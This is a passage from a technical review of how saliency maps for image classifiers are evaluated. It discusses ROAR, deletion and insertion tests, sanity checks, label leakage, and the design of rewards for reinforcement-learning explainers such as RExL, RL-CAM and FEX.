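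*Back to the Baseline* proves a more general version of this for linear classifiers. If the test replaces pixels with zero, RISE and the sliding square are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it score best.

The paper also tested a ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods and 11 replacements, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion changed a lot from one replacement to another. The ranking by insertion was much more stable, but apparently only because methods score well if they quickly bring the picture closer to the training distribution, whatever the replacement. Insertion starts from a picture with no content, and about 80% of the score came from pictures that were still far from that distribution. For deletion, most of the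 score came from fairly normal pictures.

RExL scores well on deletion, but its rank might change if the deleted pixels were replaced with something else. Its poor insertion scores depend largely on how the classifier handles strange images, so they are weaker evidence against its maps than they appear.

Whether a region is *sufficient* for a prediction also depends on what fills the rest of the input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes regions that are sufficient when fixed values fill the rest from regions that are sufficient when those values come from a probability distribution. For example, a dog's muzzle could be enough for a network to predict "dog" against a black background, but not when the rest of the picture might contain a cat.

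### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues designed a test that removes the strangeness, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on each altered collection, five for each level.
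4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test photographs.

If the map marked important pixels, the new classifiers should do badly. They can't do badly just because the pictures look odd, since they were trained on such pictures from the start.

An experiment with artificial data shows the benefit of retraining. Only four of the 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues removed the useless ones first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

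On three photograph collections, maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the pixel gradient) usually did worse than a random choice of pixels, and never better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did much better than random.

Still, ROAR tests retrained classifiers rather than the one that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. This can penalise a faithful map. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that recognises polar bears purely by the snow, because no other class in its training data has snow. A faithful map would mark the snow. With the snow removed, the new classifiers would learn to recognise the bears and their accuracy would stay high, so ROAR would rate the map as poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy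 causes a similar problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph in a dataset, neither of which used the classifier. The retrained networks were right 71% of the time when random single pixels were removed, but only 28% of the time when one random rectangle was removed. ROAR rates the rectangle as a far better explanation because accuracy was lower after its removal.

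They then blurred the maps from several explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the results in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so this bias may also explain some of their lead.

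RExL's maps are smoothed 7 by 7 grids, so they would probably do well on ROAR even if the agent had chosen its blocks at random. A fair test would compare them with random orders of the same blocks, smoothed in the same way. At its published speed, RExL would need about 28 days on one graphics card to map ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs for this test, and 25 training runs would follow. FEX would need about two and a half hours to map the same photographs. The RExL paper includes no ROAR results.

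### A flipped answer may have little to do with the evidence

RL-CAM's loop ends when the classifier makes a mistake. Sarkar and colleagues describe the later version of their framework as optimised for adversarial attacks. Any easily induced mistake counts as a success for an attack, which is a lower standard than an explanation has to meet.

Take a classifier with two classes that answers "pomeranian" whenever this margin is positive:

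$$m = 2 \times \text{face} - 2 \times \text{corner} - 1$$

The two variables are the brightness of a patch on the dog's face and of a patch in the corner of the photograph. The face patch has brightness 0.6 and the corner patch is black, at 0, so the margin is 0.2. The face patch contributes 1.2 to the margin and the corner patch contributes nothing.

Yet both patches are equally useful to an attacker. The smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, measured by L2 distance, darkens the face and brightens the corner by just over 0.05 each. A map of the altered patches would therefore give the corner the same importance as the face. This would correctly show that the classifier is sensitive to the corner, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the corner was a reason for the answer.

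The size of the marked region has a similar problem. If the margin were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the noise would need to make only a tenth of the change to alter the predicted class. A photograph near the boundary between two classes may therefore get a tiny map even if the evidence covers the whole dog.

Two simple checks would show how serious this is for RL-CAM. Researchers could replace the whole marked region, trying several different fillings, and see whether the answer still changes. They could also run the same search but exclude the marked region. If noise elsewhere changed the answer just as easily, there would be no special reason to treat the region as the explanation.

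### Overlap with the object

Sarkar and colleagues evaluated their maps with segmentation measures. This isn't circular, because they didn't train their agent on object overlap. But segmentation measures test localisation, and a map can locate the object without being faithful.

In the polar bear example, the faithful map marks the snow, so its IoU with the bear is 0. A map that outlines the bear perfectly has an IoU of 1, even though the classifier ignored those pixels. The unfaithful map therefore scores higher by the largest possible margin, in the kind of case where people most need an accurate explanation.

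Most classifiers use the object to some extent, so overlap between the map and the object is some evidence that the map is faithful. Maps that mark empty sky in many photographs are probably noise.

### Better rewards

An obvious improvement is to reward removal and insertion together. Dabkowski and Gal did this in 2017, without reinforcement learning. For a mask $M$ over photograph $X$, they trained a network to minimise

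$$L(M) = \lambda_1\,\text{TV}(M) + \lambda_2\,\text{AV}(M) - \log f_c(\text{kept}) + \lambda_3\, f_c(\text{removed})^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $f_c(\text{kept})$ is the class probability when only the marked region is visible, and $f_c(\text{removed})$ is the probability when only the rest of the image is visible. TV measures the mask's roughness and AV is its average value, so the objective penalizes ragged or large masks. Schinagl and colleagues' training objective also combines keeping and removing the region. Both teams sent gradients through the classifier.

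None of RExL, RL-CAM, McXai and FEX has a reward of this kind. For RExL, it could be as simple as

$$r_t = q_t - p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability with the chosen blocks hidden, as now, and $q_t$ is the probability with only those blocks visible. In the dog-breed example, the average reward would be 0.67 for the order that puts the body second and 0.41 for the one that leaves it until last, so the agent would finally have a reason to care. The cost is a second query at each step, or 98 per episode.

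A better but harder way to fill in the hidden pixels is to draw them from their distribution given the visible ones. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only approach consistent with the rules of probability. A generative image model can approximate this distribution, but *Back to the Baseline* describes a case where the method fails. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the generative model will replace hidden snow with more snow. The classifier's probability for "husky" won't fall, so the snow will seem unimportant.

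That paper proposes a different filling: an image optimised so that the classifier's second-to-last layer outputs only zeros. This filling removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to normal images, but making it requires the classifier's gradients, so it can't be used with black-box access. Dabkowski and Gal's method takes less computation. They picked a new filling at random each time, either a heavy blur or a random colour with noise, so that their network couldn't adapt to any one of them. RExL trains its agent with noise alone and could easily adopt this method. Because a policy gradient doesn't differentiate the reward, an agent could even be trained with a generative model or several fillings at once, which is an advantage of reinforcement learning here.

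Size penalties are the only item on this list that reinforcement learning methods already use. INVASE subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each selected feature, and Pan and colleagues divide the reward by the number of visible patches. Division can favour one weak patch over twenty that together give a confident answer. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead defines a good explainer as one that keeps the classifier's output as close as possible to the original while showing no more than a set number of features on average. With a limit of twenty patches, the twenty would score higher than the one. But someone has to choose the limit, and no single number suits both a close-up of a dog and a distant bird.

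The final test should use a measure that played no part in the training, whatever the reward. Jethani and colleagues propose one called EVAL-X, a separate network trained on inputs with a random half of the features hidden, so masked images resemble its training inputs. If EVAL-X is trained on the true labels, it shares ROAR's weakness, because it then describes the data and not the classifier. Training it on the classifier's outputs would reduce that problem.

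Dabkowski and Gal's test keeps the original classifier and needs no filling. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it. The score is $\log a - \log p$, where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture, counted as at least 0.05, and $p$ is the class probability. Lower is better. A rectangle covering a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.28, while the whole picture with the same probability scores 0.11. The test unfairly penalizes maps with two marked regions far apart, and it checks only sufficiency. But it takes one query per photograph, and researchers could run it on the existing RExL, RL-CAM and FEX maps without training anything.

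## Does the map show what the classifier used, or what the agent knows?

The map can show either. RISE and Grad-CAM compute each map from only the photograph and the classifier. A trained agent also uses what it learned from thousands of other photographs. It could learn to recognise dogs and mark their faces, which would look like a good explanation on most photographs even if the classifier had used something else.

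### Passing the answer on through the choice of pixels

Jethani and colleagues studied an extreme version of this problem in methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses which pixels to keep, and a predictor guesses the label from those pixels. INVASE works this way, and so does L2X, which keeps a fixed number of pixels. The two networks share one goal, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid x_S) - \lambda\,R(S)\big]$$

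where $x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ visible and $R(S)$ is a penalty on the number of pixels. (L2X sets a limit instead of a penalty.)

This formula doesn't require the kept pixels to contain any evidence. Suppose the images show handwritten digits. The selector can recognise the digit from the full image, then keep only pixel number 3 for a 3, pixel number 7 for a 7, and so on. The predictor learns to identify the digit from which pixel was kept, ignoring how bright it is. The predictions are accurate and the penalty is tiny, but the chosen pixel doesn't show what in the image identifies the digit.

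Their Lemma 1 states that the optimal selector keeps at most one pixel per image if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the penalty grows with every pixel kept. The penalty therefore favors the code over showing real evidence, which usually takes more pixels. A second result covers uncertain labels. A 28 by 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and each pair could stand for a different set of class probabilities, such as 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 9.

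The experiment used 70,000 digit images. A network given the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of that accuracy. They then checked the selected pixels with an independent evaluator, EVAL-X.

| Method | Predictor trained on the selector's choices | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
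|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | Yes | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Yes | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Yes | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | No | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's predictor classifies the digit correctly from a single pixel 96.0% of the time, while the independent evaluator, EVAL-X, does little better than chance. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the two networks together. Its low score under EVAL-X suggests that joint training, rather than some detail of the optimiser, causes the problem. BASE-X often encoded a 1 or a 7 by keeping few pixels or none.

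The sparsest setting encourages codes, so these drops may be larger than with looser limits. They still show that a method can produce useless maps despite excellent accuracy.

### How EVAL-X and REAL-X block the code

EVAL-X trains its evaluator on random masks. Since these have nothing to do with the label, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from the mask and must use the pixels' values. ROAR lacks this protection because its retrained networks can learn to infer the label from which pixels were removed.

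REAL-X builds the same idea into the explainer. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked images, and its selector learns to choose a small set of pixels from which that predictor can predict the label. The selector is trained with a lower-variance relative of the score-function gradient used in FEX.

Jethani and colleagues also trained the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected parts gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections are more useful to doctors, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the radiologists were judging the medical content of the selections and not what a particular network had used.

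EVAL-X can also give high scores to explanations that don't show what the model used. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested it on film reviews with explanations made without using the prediction model, except to get its predicted labels. One method, based on how strongly each word is associated with a label, let the evaluator reach 83.7% accuracy from only ten words. A word like "superb" is real evidence of a positive review, so it helps an independent evaluator predict the label even if the model under study never used it. An explainer that recognises dogs and marks their faces could score well for the same reason.

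### Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random ones

REAL-X's predictor has a hard job, because it must cope with any random subset of the pixels. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep joint training and change how the method hides a feature. The selector gives feature $j$ a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes across the dataset. If hidden features always become zero, the predictor only has to learn what a zero means. With random but ordinary values, it's much harder to tell which features the selector has hidden. The formula is also differentiable, so training needs no policy gradient.

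The main test is for a subtler code. In three artificial datasets with 11 features, the sign of the last feature decides which of the others affect the label. This "switch" matters in every example, but a jointly trained pair can hide it only when it is positive, for example, and treat the resulting zero as meaning "positive". That should make the method miss the switch half the time. INVASE found it in about 51% of examples and L2X in about 58%, while the median for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek was 100%. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only the missed switches, INVASE's share of important features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

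Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 examples, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. On real credit-card features with artificial labels, INVASE did better than Hide&Seek on two of the six tasks. On images of 3s and 8s, only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left side of the digit, where the two shapes differ.

The method may not carry over easily to photographs. It is proven to prevent leakage only if it hides features completely and draws the replacements to fit the visible features, but in practice it draws each replacement separately. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually very similar, so a separately drawn pixel would stand out as noise, and a predictor could learn to spot it. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in tests with strongly correlated features, but there were only 11 features.

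### What a fixed classifier prevents

RExL, RL-CAM and FEX all explain a trained classifier that doesn't change. The classifier can't learn that a lone patch in the top left corner means "pomeranian", so it and the agent can't develop this kind of code. But the agent can still exploit patterns that the classifier already responds to strangely. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) warns that a network trained to mask images for a fixed classifier can learn such adversarial patterns.

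The protection disappears if the classifier also learns from the agent's masks. Pan and colleagues suggest training FEX's explainer jointly with the classifier to reduce the need for a large separate dataset. That would be safe if the classifier trained only on whole or randomly masked photographs, but if it trained on photographs masked by the explainer, the two could develop a code, as INVASE's networks do.

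A weaker problem remains even with a fixed classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of Pomeranians by the face and the other 5% by the sofa. An agent that always marks the face might earn a reward of 0.8 on the typical photographs and 0.2 on the others, for an average of 0.77. An agent that marks the right region every time would average 0.80. Training gives little incentive to close such a small gap, and a test on average scores would barely reveal it, even though people most need the map for the sofa photographs.

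How serious this could be depends on what information the agent receives and how often the method queries the classifier. The comparison below comes from analyzing the three designs, not from experiments.

| Method | What the agent receives | Queries to explain one photograph | Effect of changing the classifier but not the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX | The whole photograph | None | The map stays the same |
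| RExL | The partly hidden photograph, through its own ResNet-50 | About 50 | The weights change, but often not the ranking |
| RL-CAM | The classifier's responses and the amount of distortion | More than 12,000 per step | The ranking of patches changes |

#### FEX

FEX's explainer must also be a classifier, because the KL term in its training requires it to estimate the probability of "pomeranian" from the photograph. On a new photograph, the maps reflect the explainer's own estimate. If someone later retrains the classifier to ignore sofas, FEX will return the same maps as before.

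The explainer's maps may still be accurate, because the rewards came from the real classifier and training on 1.3 million photographs may have taught the explainer a lot about how that classifier behaves. But each map is a prediction about the classifier, and the explaining step doesn't check it. Users could partly check a map with one query, by comparing the classifier's actual output with the probabilities implied by the map levels, and distrust the map if they disagree. Agreement wouldn't show that the map marks the right region, since both networks could output "pomeranian" for different reasons.

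#### RExL

RExL's agent can also recognise objects through its own trained ResNet-50, and the dataset-specific agent receives the class to explain. Neither input includes the classifier's current probability, so the classifier affects the order in which the agent hides the blocks only through past training.

The classifier's responses do enter the map afterwards, as weights, but at $\lambda = 1$ they have surprisingly little influence on the ranking. Suppose an agent trained on a classifier that uses faces hides the face, the ball, the sofa and the sky, in that order. Someone then swaps in a classifier that uses sofas. Both classifiers start at 0.90 for "pomeranian":

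| | Face | Ball | Sofa | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifier: probability after hiding | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sofa classifier: probability after hiding | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Face classifier: weight at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sofa classifier: weight at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Sofa classifier: weight at $\lambda = 0$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

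At $\lambda = 1$, both maps follow the agent's order, with the face first and the sofa third. At $\lambda = 0$, the map for the second classifier correctly puts the sofa first. Agarwal and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for their main results, the setting at which the ranking depends most on the agent and least on the classifier's current responses.

#### RL-CAM

Sarkar and colleagues give their agent no picture, so it can't recognise a dog by sight. The classifier's responses determine the order of the patches. Of the three agents, this one is the least able to substitute its own knowledge for the classifier's.

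### The randomisation test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes a standard test of whether a map depends on the classifier. The test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the classifier learned.

The main version randomises the weights in stages, from the last layer back to the first. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. The paper compared each new map with the original by eye and with several numerical measures, including the rank correlation between their pixels.

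| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights. In the maps from the methods with mixed results, a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, although the signs of the pixel values were soon scrambled. These methods multiply the gradient by the image or something close to it, so the shape of the bird appears in the map even when the gradient is noise.

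A second test trains a new classifier on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This classifier can't have learned the real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained one. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still highlighted most of the digit, which could easily be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

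The paper also shows that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, can produce pictures very similar to some saliency maps. People who judge maps by eye may therefore be approving an outline of the object.

The verdicts depend somewhat on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the structural measure SSIM put Grad-CAM close to the two methods that failed, though the paper counts Grad-CAM as passing overall. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, but that results depended on how the weights were randomised. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

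These results weaken a common argument for abandoning gradients, that gradient-based maps are unreliable. Particular modifications of the gradient failed the tests, but Grad-CAM, one of the methods that RExL, RL-CAM and FEX all try to beat, passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, though, because a map can depend on the classifier's weights and still mark the wrong regions.

### Testing a trained agent

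Researchers can apply the test to a trained agent by randomising the classifier, then either keeping the old agent or training a new one on the randomised classifier. The papers that introduced RExL and FEX report neither version.

FEX is certain to fail with the old agent, because its map depends only on the photograph and the agent. Like an edge detector, though far more sophisticated, it produces the same map whatever the classifier. This failure is a fair warning to anyone who updates a classifier and keeps the old agent, but it is too harsh a verdict on FEX, since Pan and colleagues intend each agent for the classifier that trained it.

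RExL would probably pass the test with the old agent, but passing would tell us little. A classifier with random weights gives nearly the same probability whatever the agent hides, so the drops in probability are tiny and irregular, and scaling them to sum to 1 produces a meaningless map. The map would change a great deal even though the agent still hid blocks in the same order. Comparing the orders would be more informative, and they would be identical if the software reused the same noise. In the VOC experiments, where the agent's ResNet-50 may be the same network as the classifier, the researchers would also have to decide whether to randomise the agent's copy.

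To run the test, RL-CAM's loop would have to track the predicted class instead of the true one, because a network with random weights and 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong from the start. Randomizing the weights should then change the map, because the probing would rank the patches differently.

Training a new agent is the better test of whether the agent's own knowledge shapes the map. For FEX, a randomised classifier would give nearly the same probability for any mask, so the reward would depend almost entirely on how many patches are visible. The agent would learn to hide as many patches as possible, and the reward would not favour showing the dog over the sky. If the maps still picked out the dog, that would have to come from the explainer's initial weights. Repeating the test with a randomly initialised explainer would confirm this. At five hours per training run, 17 stages would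 take about 85 hours on a single graphics processor.

Random weights are an extreme case, so comparing two working classifiers might be more useful. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes two equally accurate classifiers, one using only the left half of each image and the other only the right. A faithful explainer has to produce different maps for them, but an agent that has only learned to find dogs would mark the whole dog both times.

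That paper regards the difference as a defect, because its goal is a map of everything that could help any classifier. It therefore trains its masking network in a way that doesn't depend on one particular classifier. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* treats the two kinds of map as answers to fundamentally different questions. A map of all the useful evidence is reasonable to want, for instance to locate objects without human-drawn outlines, but it can't show why a particular classifier gave its answer.

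### When the map is made for one class

A map can also mislead because the method is given the class to explain. In the earlier example, the classifier gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.8 for the whole photograph and 0.9 when only the face is visible. A map for "pomeranian" marks the face and leaves out the ball. Someone who looks only at the marked part will think the classifier had stronger evidence for "pomeranian" than it did.

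Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies" from "pt denies chest pain" in the hospital note. They prove that when a method uses the true label to make its map, the selected features can predict that label better than all the features together, even on average. Using the predicted label prevents this on average, but the map can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases.

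Their alternative is a "distribution-aware" method, which looks for features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. Suppose that, in the dog photograph, all the remaining probability goes to "tennis ball". The whole photograph then gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the face alone gives 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence between the two is

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$$

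Adding the ball brings this to zero, so the ball gets some credit. In a map for "pomeranian" alone, the ball would count as evidence against the class.

They tested ten methods on heart signals, retinal photographs and hospital notes. On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods scored better with a subset of the features than with all of them when they used the true label. Errors in the evaluator could explain part of this, but the distribution-aware methods exceeded the full-feature score only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the excess.

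The results with the predicted label were mixed. Each score below is the log-likelihood of the true label, averaged as the evaluator receives more of the top-ranked features. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Distribution-aware | Heart signals | Retinas | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Yes | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| FastSHAP-KL | Yes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL | Yes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
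| FastSHAP | No | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | No | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | No | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | No | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

A distribution-aware method came first on two datasets, but LIME and another class-dependent method tied for first on the third. Grad-CAM scored almost the same as REAL-X on heart signals and came last on retinas. REAL-X has no score for the hospital notes because its training failed at all five settings tried. This was probably because score-function gradients need more tuning on that data. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of gradient, so it may have the same problem in practice.

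RExL, RL-CAM and FEX all make their maps for one class at a time. This is appropriate for explaining what raised or lowered the probability of "pomeranian", but less so for fairly summarizing the evidence in the photograph. RL-CAM also uses the true label and produces no map when the classifier is wrong, so anyone who sees a map can tell that the classifier was correct.

An agent could learn from a distribution-aware reward without access to the classifier's internals. FEX, for example, could reward masks that keep the KL divergence small while showing few patches. Computing this reward requires only the full set of class probabilities, which the classifier already returns with every query.
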